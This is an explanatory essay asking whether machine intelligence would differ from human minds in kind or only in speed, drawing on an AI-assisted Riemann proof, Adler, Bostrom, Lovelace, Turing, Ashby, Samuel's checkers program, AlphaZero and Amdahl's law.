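# Would human-level machine intelligence differ from ours in kind or only in speed, and what would it be for a machine to understand?

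## The question and the terms it needs

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do the intellectual work a capable human can do, across most fields. Some people who take the prospect seriously expect a mind like ours running faster, perhaps in many copies. Others expect a different sort of mind, able to think things that no person could, however long she tried. A related dispute is whether a machine could understand something its builders do not, or could only give correct answers about it. Both disputes are older than the machines that now make them pressing, and a recent case from mathematics shows why each matters.

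### A correct answer that its makers did not have

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found while working with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis forward in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), which thin out along the number line: 25 percent of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8 percent of those up to a million. Riemann tied their distribution to the zeta function, which for numbers above 1 is the sum

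$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, that is, numbers with a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, every one of those other points has a real part of exactly 1/2. An online database holds more than 103 billion of them, as *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) notes, and all have real part 1/2. That is still no proof, because infinitely many remain. A computer a million times faster would lengthen the list (or, if the hypothesis were false, might turn up an exception) without ever finishing it.

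Instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a small checking program can test every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the two organisations that look after Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof. Their members had run several independent checkers on it, including two formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These checks make the proof about as certain to be correct as any in mathematics.

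It is less clear who contributed what. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which relied on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. By his own account, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he found that a chain of mathematical transformations could replace that technique, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) credits Claude with suggesting the chain itself. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it supplied.

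People at the company that made the machine now have a correct answer they could not have given without it. Could they have reached that answer on their own with more time?

Mathematicians worked on the problem for 167 years without proving it, which suggests that the theorem was beyond human reach, but there is evidence against this. On the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof on which he had worked for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it credible and without major gaps, according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Conrad supervised Masullo's doctorate, so he is well informed but not impartial, and other mathematicians are still working through the draft. If the proof holds up, it would show that a person could reach the theorem by a different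 route, but it would leave open whether people could have found Claude's proof.

A remark by the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating shows how hard it is to tell what was missing. He was speaking of an earlier AI proof, from October 2026, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof drew on many ideas people had toyed with, but that perhaps they had lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together" the pieces. More time might well make up for a lack of courage or foresight, but it is much less clear that it would make up for a lack of mental capacity.

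Does Claude understand the proof? Lean's certificate cannot settle this, because it establishes only that the steps are valid. Lean's checker went through all 17 million lines without error, and nobody credits it with understanding number theory. Claude produced the steps, which the checker cannot do, but people can produce or endorse correct steps without what philosophers call grasping, which is seeing why an explanation holds and not merely accepting it. Alpöge warned that his own account of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense".

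### Programs, networks and language models

A program is a list of instructions that a computer follows exactly. Lean's checker is a traditional program, in which people wrote every rule. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts it with modern AI models, which are "fuzzy and statistical". Those models are neural networks. A program runs a neural network too, but its instructions cover little more than multiplying and adding. Each unit in the network takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. What the network does with an input depends on its weights. A large network has billions of weights, which are set by a training program rather than chosen by a person. The training program starts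 with random weights. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats these steps a huge number of times, with one example after another.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Current chatbots and AI agents, including Claude, are built on language models. Given a passage, the model produces a probability for each word (or fragment of a word) that might come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability of $p$, its error is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. To write, the system picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

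Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This works unusually well for mathematics because a proof checker like Lean can verify the attempts without human help. Google DeepMind trained its proof-finding system AlphaProof on about 80 million mathematical statements in formal code, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). When the system is given a hard problem, it also generates millions of similar ones and trains on them. Its developers chose the training material and how attempts were checked, but did not write the proofs.

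The results have come quickly. In August 2026 Claude put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of code, which stated the goal. In October the AI company OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The count is from Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. A solution of the full Riemann hypothesis arrived in November, though The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* recounts that in October Terence Tao, one of the most distinguished living mathematicians, did not expect one before 2050.

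None of this is human-level machine intelligence as defined above, which has to extend across most fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill does not extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. That worry seems fair, since no program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof. Still, machines are already good enough in one demanding field that the questions about time and understanding apply to real cases.

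### Difference in degree and difference in kind

The phrase "a different sort of mind" is vague, and the most useful tool for clarifying it comes from the American philosopher Mortimer Adler. In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), he asked how humans differ from other animals. Charles Darwin had held that the mental difference, however great, is "certainly one of degree". Adler singled out that sentence for attack in a discussion summarised on the blog Cleoclassical (2017). He also distinguished two meanings of "different in kind".

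In an essay available from The Great Ideas (2022), he writes that two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks. A difference in kind is superficial if it depends on an underlying difference in degree that has passed some threshold, and radical if it depends on a factor that only one of them has.

For example, water at 20 degrees and water at 90 degrees differ in degree. At sea level, water boils at 100 degrees, and the steam, unlike any liquid, expands to fill whatever room it has and is easy to compress. That is a difference in kind, but a superficial one, because it arises only from the molecules gaining enough energy to break away from one another. If you boil dry a pan of seawater and a pan of distilled water, only the seawater leaves a crust of salt. No amount of extra heat will put salt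 in the other pan, so the difference between the pans is a rough picture of a radical difference.

"Superficial" is a technical term here, and a superficial difference can still be important. Steam can drive a turbine, for example, which warm water can't do. The difference is called superficial because more of the same, in this case heat, is enough to produce it. In the dispute over machines, people who speak of a difference in kind without qualification generally mean the stronger claim, that one mind has an ability the other lacks altogether and could not gain from more of its present abilities.

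If a machine can keep track of a million steps of an argument and a person can manage only a handful, the difference is one of degree. It might let the machine find proofs that no unaided person ever finds, which would be a superficial difference in kind. For a radical difference in kind, the machine would need something that no increase in human memory or speed could produce, perhaps a way of forming concepts. The length of the Riemann proof is evidence only for the difference in degree.

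In a recorded lecture, *Mortimer Adler lectures; The difference it makes, part 2*, Adler treats a machine's success in a test of conversation as something that could show the human difference from animals to be superficial. The reasoning is that a machine has only material parts, so if it could converse as people do, enough matter in the right arrangement would account for human thought, with no immaterial ingredient. Language models now converse fluently, but that decides Adler's question only if fluent conversation is a reliable sign of thought, which people dispute.

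### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Adler's terms classify differences between any two minds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies the ways a mind could surpass ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, sets out three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that we cannot do in practice. Bostrom compares its advantage over us to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular cognitive capability.

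Speed and numbers help in different ways. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only somewhat sooner. Groups have the advantage of their members' varied knowledge. Existing systems already combine speed and numbers. In the Fermat project, a team of Claude agents worked in parallel, writing statements, checking one another's statements and proving them.

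Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence refers to work that we cannot do "in practice", which includes both work that would take us ten thousand years and work that we could not do in any length of time. Only the ability to do the second kind would make a quality superintelligence radically different from us in Adler's sense. Someone can therefore accept that quality superintelligence is possible without taking a side on whether it would differ from us in kind.

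Bostrom also distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes the tasks it can get done by first creating another mind that can do them. He argues that the three forms differ in direct reach, since each is good at different things, but may have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for example, could spend the equivalent of centuries of human thought on designing a better one. This assumes that the design work would succeed, which is plausible but unproven.

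The distinction clarifies the question of whether Claude's makers could have reached the proof with more time. They did reach it indirectly, by building Claude, so the question is only interesting if it means reaching it directly, by their own thinking.

### Why the two questions depend on each other

Indirect reach is defined by tasks done, and a mind can get a task done without understanding how. Someone can commission a proof, have it checked, and end up with a correct theorem but no idea why it is true. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an argument that gives people no insight should not count as a proof. Even if it does count, the person who commissioned it can have the answer without understanding it. How much speed could give a machine depends on whether the machine, too, can produce the answer without understanding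 it.

Suppose first that understanding a subject just is giving correct answers about it reliably and over a wide enough range. Then speed is enough to produce understanding wherever a long enough series of ordinary steps leads to the right answers. A fast mind and a slow one would differ only in how long they took to reach those answers.

Suppose instead that understanding takes something more, such as grasping why the answer holds. Speed might still be enough if patient work can build up that grasp too. The physicist David Deutsch defends a strong version of this view, in which humans are already universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. But some minds might have cognitive closure, an inability to form the concepts a subject requires, however long they try. Making such a mind faster would increase its output about the subject but not its understanding. An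 extreme case is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs every possible input with an output, which would only return the same entries sooner if it ran a thousand times faster.

The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are compatible with all of these views, because they would read the same whether or not Claude understood the argument, and whether people could have found it in another century or never. Evidence on either question has to come from how a system arrives at its answers and what it can do with them when the problem changes.

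## How a machine can go beyond what its maker put in

An argument older than any working computer holds that a machine can only give back what people put into it. If so, Claude's proof was in some way already there in its builders' work, and no machine could understand something that its makers do not. The argument reaches this conclusion without examining how any system works.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

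In the nineteenth century, the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage planned but never completed the Analytical Engine, a programmable computer that would have run on wheels and cards. Ada Lovelace wrote in her 1843 notes on the design that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

An older principle lies behind her remark, that an effect cannot contain more than its cause. Theologians relied on it in the Argument from Design, which infers a divine designer from the design visible in nature. Applied to computers, it suggests that all of a chess program's skill must have come from the programmer. But a match that holds very little energy can burn down a forest, because the rest of the energy was in the trees. The principle limits a machine to what its maker put in only if the maker is the only cause of what the machine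 can do.

The best-known reply to Lovelace came from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) quotes her and begins by pointing out that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that it could carry out any computation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If any digital computer can originate something, then a large and fast enough Analytical Engine could run the same program and originate it too. So the engine may have had the ability Lovelace denied it, though Turing agrees that she had no evidence that it did. This argument doesn't show that any computer does originate things.

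He then takes up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replies that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he had not worked out what to expect or had done it carelessly. He traces the objection to a mistake he thinks philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to: assuming that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind.

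A puzzle from elsewhere in Turing's paper shows why that is a mistake. The puzzle is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only one number fits this description, but someone can understand every word of it without knowing which number it is. A program that starts at 51 and tries each number in turn will stop at 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. The program's author had to know how to test a number but did not need to know the answer.

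A critic can fairly reply that the programmer could have found 81 herself in a few minutes. Turing also made a stronger argument. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could converse like an adult. He proposed writing a simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it, partly by signals of reward and punishment that make the behaviour just before them more or less likely to recur. He expected that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it.

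A computer can learn if some of its rules stay fixed and direct changes to the others. This is how Turing explains why a learning machine can seem contradictory, since a computer's rules are supposed to fix everything it will ever do. The rules that change have "only an ephemeral validity", and he suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress keeps passing and repealing ordinary laws under it. In the networks described earlier, the training procedure stays fixed while it changes the weights.

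Turing also points out that Lovelace never wrote that the machine can do *only* what we know how to order it to do. Later objectors added the word "only". Adler, in *The Challenge to the Computer* (republished in 2022), accepts the objection for completely programmed computers, so he leaves them out and discusses what he calls "robots", machines built to simulate human learning, problem-solving, discovery and decision.

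### Ashby's two stages of selection

Turing was rather vague about how a taught machine could come to have something that neither its program nor its teacher supplied. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), addressed this question in his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* As the editor of his collected papers explains in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby wanted to know whether a machine could show more design than its designer had put into it, which the Argument from Design takes to be impossible. He set aside wins by brute analysis, such as when a designer who can look three moves ahead loses to a machine he built to look ten moves ahead by the same method. That possibility was already familiar. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer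 at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had allowed that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer".

Ashby's fullest account of the mechanism is in his 1956 paper *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. He considers a critic who says that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than its designer can. Ashby replies that medieval engineers could have argued just as well that no machine worked by a man could put out more work than the man put in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal into a furnace. The shovelling takes a little energy, and the burning coal releases far more. Energy is conserved at both stages, but the stoker's effort is amplified because it draws on a second, larger source of energy.

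Ashby thought intelligence could be amplified in the same way, because he saw it as mainly a matter of selection. New ideas are easy to produce. By his calculation, the random turns of colliding molecules in one cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also spell out a vast number of false equations, and a mathematician is someone who can pick out the true one.

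So a designer needs a source of random variety, a test for success, and a connection between them that keeps the variety coming until something passes. Ashby had built such a device, the homeostat, from four boxes of components that acted on one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle in their central positions, the device switched among about 300,000 combinations of conditions inside the boxes, taken from a table of random numbers, until they did. Ashby had decided what counted as stable but had not foreseen which combinations would achieve it.

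He measured the gain in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices a selection is equivalent to. Suppose he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and tells his secretary to ring Green. His choice between the two is one bit. The secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of about 15.6 bits, since $2^{15.6}$ is roughly 50,000.

For chess, the random source would supply different ways of playing, and the machine would try them in games and keep those that won. The designer must know the rules and be able to recognise checkmate, as a beginner can, but need not know which ways of playing lead to it.

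One can object that the random variations also came from the designer, since he supplied the table of numbers. Ashby's remedy is to connect the machine to a natural source of noise, such as a faulty vacuum tube. A more serious difficulty is how long the search would take. His equation has 13 symbols, each of which could be any of about 50, so there are about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ strings of that length. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need nearly 400,000 years to test them all. Blind variation is hopeless for anything much longer, so practical systems have to use each failure to guide the next attempt.

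The mechanism also works only when a test for the answer is easier to state than the answer is to find. Chess has such a test, and so does formal proof, where Lean can check an argument that nobody knew how to construct. It is much less clear what test a designer would write for a good novel or a wise policy. In those cases, the objection that a machine can do no more than its maker still has some force, because if a poor judge builds his own standard into a machine, its selections will be good only by that standard.

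Where a suitable test exists, though, Ashby argues that a machine can go beyond what its builder put in without violating the old principle that an effect contains no more than its causes. In the editor's summary, the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that sends it information, so the builder is only one of the causes.

### Wiener and Samuel disagree about a checkers program

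By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, used it as evidence in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. Learning checkers programs beat the people who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he credits them with originality in their tactics and even in how they weigh the elements of their strategy. He worries that human criticism of such machines might come too late.

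Samuel answered in the same journal that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

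Samuel's position is strange, because he wrote the program. A year earlier he had reported in the *IBM Journal* that a computer can learn, in only 8 or 10 hours, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He and Wiener therefore agreed on the main fact. To see what they disagreed about, we need to look at how the program worked.

Samuel estimated that a complete search of checkers would involve about $10^{40}$ choices of moves, far too many for any machine. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. It chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would also play well. It learned mostly by changing the weights.

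### A scoring rule that corrects its author

A version with only two features is small enough to follow by hand. Let

$$\text{score} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$$

where $f_1$ is how many more pieces the program has in the centre than its opponent, and $f_2$ is how many more it has on the edge. The designer, who is a poor player, thinks that the edge is safe and the centre makes no difference, so she starts with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$. She also writes a rule for changing the weights. After each game, take a position from the middle of it and compare its score with the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Then change each weight by

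$$\text{change in } w_i = 0.1 \times (z - \text{score}) \times f_i$$

If the position turns out better than its score, the rule raises the weight of whatever the program had more of and lowers the weight of whatever it had less of. Here are four invented games.

| Game | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $z$ | Score | $z$ − score | New $w_1$ | New $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
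| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1.20 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | +1 | −0.10 | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 | −1.28 | 0.73 | −0.12 |

Suppose the program can either gain one piece in the centre or put two more on the edge. With the designer's weights, the centre move scores 0 and the edge move scores 2, so the program plays to the edge. After four games, the centre move scores 0.73 and the edge move about −0.23, so it plays to the centre. The designer wrote every instruction the program follows, yet it no longer plays the move she would have recommended. She never typed in the new weights, 0.73 and −0.12, and the same instructions would have produced different ones if the games had gone differently.

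Samuel's rule was more elaborate. It compared a position's score with a later score obtained by looking further ahead, without waiting for the final result, and recorded which features tended to go with errors in which direction. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, replacing those that proved unhelpful with others from the list. Samuel trained it by having two copies, Alpha and Beta, play each other. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game and took over Alpha's once Alpha had proved the better player.

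In one series of games, many of the features started with the wrong sign, so the program counted advantages as drawbacks or the reverse. This became clear after 13 or 14 games, and the learning procedure corrected the signs. By the end of 42 games, the procedure had made 1,039 sets of adjustments. The feature with the largest weight combined mobility with control of the centre, and its weight was negative. Control of the centre by kings had a large positive weight. The procedure had dropped a simple measure of mobility after adjusting its weight 707 times.

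This is hard to reconcile with Samuel's claim that nothing came out which he had not put in, unless "put in" has a very broad meaning. He had not put in the final weights, and some of what he did put in was wrong. He could correctly reply that the weights follow from his instructions, the starting settings and the games, but in that sense 81 was also "put in" when someone wrote down the puzzle. If a result counts as "put in" whenever it follows from what came before, the claim is true of every machine that works properly, and it doesn't show whether the maker already had the result.

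Wiener was right about the weights, but "originality" may be too strong a word for the rest of what the program did. Samuel had drawn up the whole list of features himself and wrote that he knew of no satisfactory way to make the program invent its own. He also made four important repairs to the learning procedure between two series of games. And he had to set the program's goal by giving the feature that counted pieces a fixed positive weight. With the sign reversed, the program would have learned to give its pieces away more and more skilfully. After 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a corner. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel's follow-up paper, reported that a much better version could not yet outplay the masters.

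Samuel did not change his mind. In comments he drafted for a colleague, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid", but by then he was writing about danger and did not return to the question of originality.

### AlphaZero and the missing list of features

Much of the case for Samuel's view rests on that hand-made list. AlphaZero, which DeepMind made public in 2017, has no such list. The program learns chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Its designers gave it the rules of each game but no human games to study and no advice about good play.

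AlphaZero uses a neural network that starts with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$ and a number $v$, its estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move a search program explores possible continuations, spending most effort on those that the network rates highly. The share of the search that each move receives, $\pi_a$, is usually a better guide to the right move than the network's first guess, because the search has looked at what happens next. AlphaZero then picks a move, and plays both sides until the game ends with a result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1. Apart from a small term that discourages large weights, the training program reduces the error

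$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

The first part is small when the network predicted the result correctly. The second is small when its first guess about the moves was close to what the search recommended. Once the weights have changed, the network guides the search better, and the search then gives the network better recommendations to copy. The moves are close to random at the start, but even random games end in wins and losses, and the rules of the game begin to shape the weights through those results.

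The designers still chose the form of the network, the search method, the error to reduce and the goal of winning. They did not set any of the network's millions of weights or choose which features of the board it would use, a choice Samuel had to make by hand for his program. The system became strong enough to beat Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs.

Self-play also complicates Ashby's answer, because AlphaZero had hardly any environment to learn from. While it trained, only random numbers came in from outside. In one sense, then, the rules and the training procedure already implied its skill, just as the puzzle implied 81, and the training worked it out. Turing's point about consequences is enough to explain how this is possible. People have known the rules of chess, which fit on a page, for centuries without knowing everything that follows from them.

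### What the maker did not know, could not find or cannot follow

People who say that a machine has gone beyond its maker may mean that the maker did not know the result beforehand, could not have found it herself, or could not follow it even when shown it. The first claim is the weakest, and it is plainly true, as it was of the number puzzle and of Samuel's weights. If Lovelace's objection means that a machine can never produce what its maker did not already have, it conflicts with this first claim.

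Whether the maker could have found the result herself depends on how much time she is allowed. Samuel's machine took 7.5 milliseconds to score a position with 16 features, so it could have scored up to 4.8 million positions in ten hours. A person who took a minute for each would need about nine years without sleep. Nobody would do this in practice, but every step is simple arithmetic, so a patient person with enough paper would arrive at the same weights. The same holds in principle for AlphaZero, although the calculation would take far longer than a human lifetime.

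That does not show that people could have found the result by thinking about the game. A clerk who worked through AlphaZero's training by hand might produce excellent weights without understanding them, and still play terrible chess. The opposite case is more familiar, when someone fails to solve a riddle after an hour but understands the solution as soon as she hears it.

So people's failure to find something is poor evidence that they could not follow it. Samuel could interpret each of his program's weights because he had defined the features they belonged to. Nobody can interpret AlphaZero's weights in that way, though people can replay its games, and researchers have tried to teach some of its ideas to strong players. Wiener thought it might well be true that people can, in principle, eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they make, but he set no limit on how many years or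 generations that might take. In the case of the Riemann proof, we know for certain only that its makers did not have the result beforehand. Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument, which suggests that they are hard to follow, and his "yet" suggests that he expects to become expert in them.

### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test. They disliked Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, because they thought a program could do well at it by trickery. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it produces some output through a process it can repeat and its designer cannot explain how it did so. The process must be repeatable to rule out accidents of faulty hardware. The designer may use everything she knows about the machine, and anyone with the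 same knowledge and resources may stand in for her.

The test does give the right result in some cases. Turing once wrote a short program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from the ones they had already seen. Outsiders would be baffled, but Turing could explain every reply, so the program rightly fails the test.

The problem with the test is that "explain" is ambiguous. AlphaZero's designers can describe its training, print out its weights and trace each multiplication that led to a move. If that counts as explaining the move, no ordinary computer program could pass, however original its output. If an explanation has to give reasons that a chess player could use, AlphaZero may well pass. But so might the same network before any training, when its weights are random and it plays absurd moves that nobody could give a reason for.

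Passing would also depend on facts about the designer that are unrelated to the machine. A program might pass today and fail next year, with no change in what it does, because somebody had found a better way to analyse networks. And we don't think a composer is less original because she can tell us exactly how she arrived at a tune.

The test concerns how a result was produced, so it also doesn't settle whether the maker can understand the result. A mathematician might come to understand every line of Claude's proof without knowing how Claude found it. Engineers might one day trace how Claude found the proof, even if they don't understand the mathematics.

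Samuel's program corrected the wrong signs he had given it, which is better evidence that a machine can go beyond its maker than a designer being unable to explain what the machine did. The program would fail the Lovelace Test, because Samuel could explain how it arrived at the right signs.

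## What greater speed changes and what it leaves the same

Samuel's machine did in ten hours what would take a person about nine years, using steps that a patient person could have followed. Much of what machines do better than their makers may likewise be due only to speed. Suppose an engineer runs a human-level mind 1,000 times faster and changes nothing else, so that it keeps the same memory, concepts and bad habits. This is a modest version of what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence.

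### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

A mind a thousand times faster than ours would get through a year of thought in just under nine hours and a forty-year career in about two weeks. It could spend 167 years' worth of thought on the Riemann hypothesis in two months, although that would be the work of one mind, and many mathematicians have worked on the problem. If someone took ten seconds to answer its question, the wait would feel like nearly three hours.

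How much more a faster mind can do in a day depends on how the time a task takes grows with its size. Twice as many pages take about twice as long to proofread, so a mind 1,000 times as fast as an ordinary reader can proofread 1,000 times as many pages. Speed helps less with comparing every document in a pile with every other, because a pile twice as big contains about four times as many pairs. It helps very little when each extra item multiplies the time needed.

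| Task | Cost grows with | What 1,000 times the speed allows in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Proofread $n$ pages | $n$ | 1,000 times as many pages |
| Compare every pair among $n$ documents | $n^2$ | about 32 times as many documents |
| Try every setting of $n$ on-off switches | $2^n$ | about 10 more switches |
| Search a game $n$ moves ahead, with 30 options per move | $30^n$ | about 2 more moves |
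| Try every string of $n$ symbols, with 50 to choose from | $50^n$ | fewer than 2 more symbols |

The last row is Ashby's search for an equation. The game works like this. If each player always has 30 options, looking one move ahead means considering 30 positions, and looking two ahead (a move and the reply) means considering 900. A player 1,000 times faster can look further ahead by

$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log 30} \approx 2.03$$

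moves. If an ordinary player has time to search four moves ahead, the fast one can search six.

Chess programs avoid much of this work. Once a program has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it can ignore the other replies to that move. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) points out that this pruning does not affect which move the program picks. In the ideal case, where the program always examines the best moves first, the number of positions falls from $30^n$ to roughly $30^{n/2}$. The thousandfold speed-up then lets the program look about four extra moves ahead instead of two.

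These limits come from the method, and a better method can sometimes avoid them. A person adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 at one addition per second needs more than eleven days, while the fast mind needs about 17 minutes. But a schoolchild who knows that the numbers from 1 to $n$ add up to $n(n+1)/2$ can get 500,000,500,000 in under a minute. The fast mind might well discover the formula too, since it has plenty of time to look, but it would not know the formula just by being faster.

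Forecasting is a less clear-cut example. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews reasons to think that predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements and computation. Small errors in a weather forecast grow with time, and thinking faster does not give the forecaster more observations. But the best participants in a forecasting contest studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the rest predicted events 100 days away. Some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably did not do better by considering vastly more factors. They seem to have been better at choosing which factors to consider.

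Speed also doesn't change working memory, the small amount that someone can keep in mind at once. The same paper cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, and suspected that working memory sets the limit. The paper argues that giving a simulated brain more computer memory would not raise this limit, because it may depend on how the brain is organised. The fast mind could keep notes, as people do, and would lose almost no outside time rereading them. But it would still have to think about a complicated system a few pieces at a time, and it might miss a pattern visible only to someone who can hold all the pieces in mind together.

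### Work that has to wait

So far the fast mind has only had to think. Most projects also involve waiting for things that do not speed up, such as cells growing in a dish or a colleague replying to a letter. Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction $p$ of a project and becomes $k$ times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes $(1-p) + p/k$, so the whole goes faster by a factor of

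$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Take a project of 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and 10 of waiting, so that $p = 0.9$. With $k = 1{,}000$, the thinking takes about two hours and the waiting still takes ten days. The project goes 9.9 times faster, and an infinitely fast mind would only raise that to 10. If half the project is waiting, it goes slightly less than twice as fast. For a project to go even 500 times faster, 99.9 percent of it must be thinking.

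Unlike medicine, mathematics comes close to that, so a faster mathematician gets nearly the full benefit. The fraction isn't completely fixed, though. Ten days of waiting would feel like 27 years to the fast mind, and it could use them to plan one experiment that replaces five, or to work out which experiments are unnecessary. It could also run several at once. But planning can't shorten a trial meant to find out whether patients are healthy after five years.

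### Vinge's fast dog

Even for tasks that require only thinking, speed may not be enough. The best-known argument for this comes from a short passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented at a NASA symposium. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be something more. He admits that the strong kind is hard to describe, but offers the analogy of a dog made to think enormously faster, and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

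Vinge thinks a dog whose mind ran at 1,000 times normal speed would live through a thousand years in one year and still be a dog. He later applied the same reasoning to people. In an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he considered uploads (human minds copied onto computers) and wrote that raising their clock rate alone would give only weak superhumanity. Even immortality would leave them within the limits of the "original blueprint".

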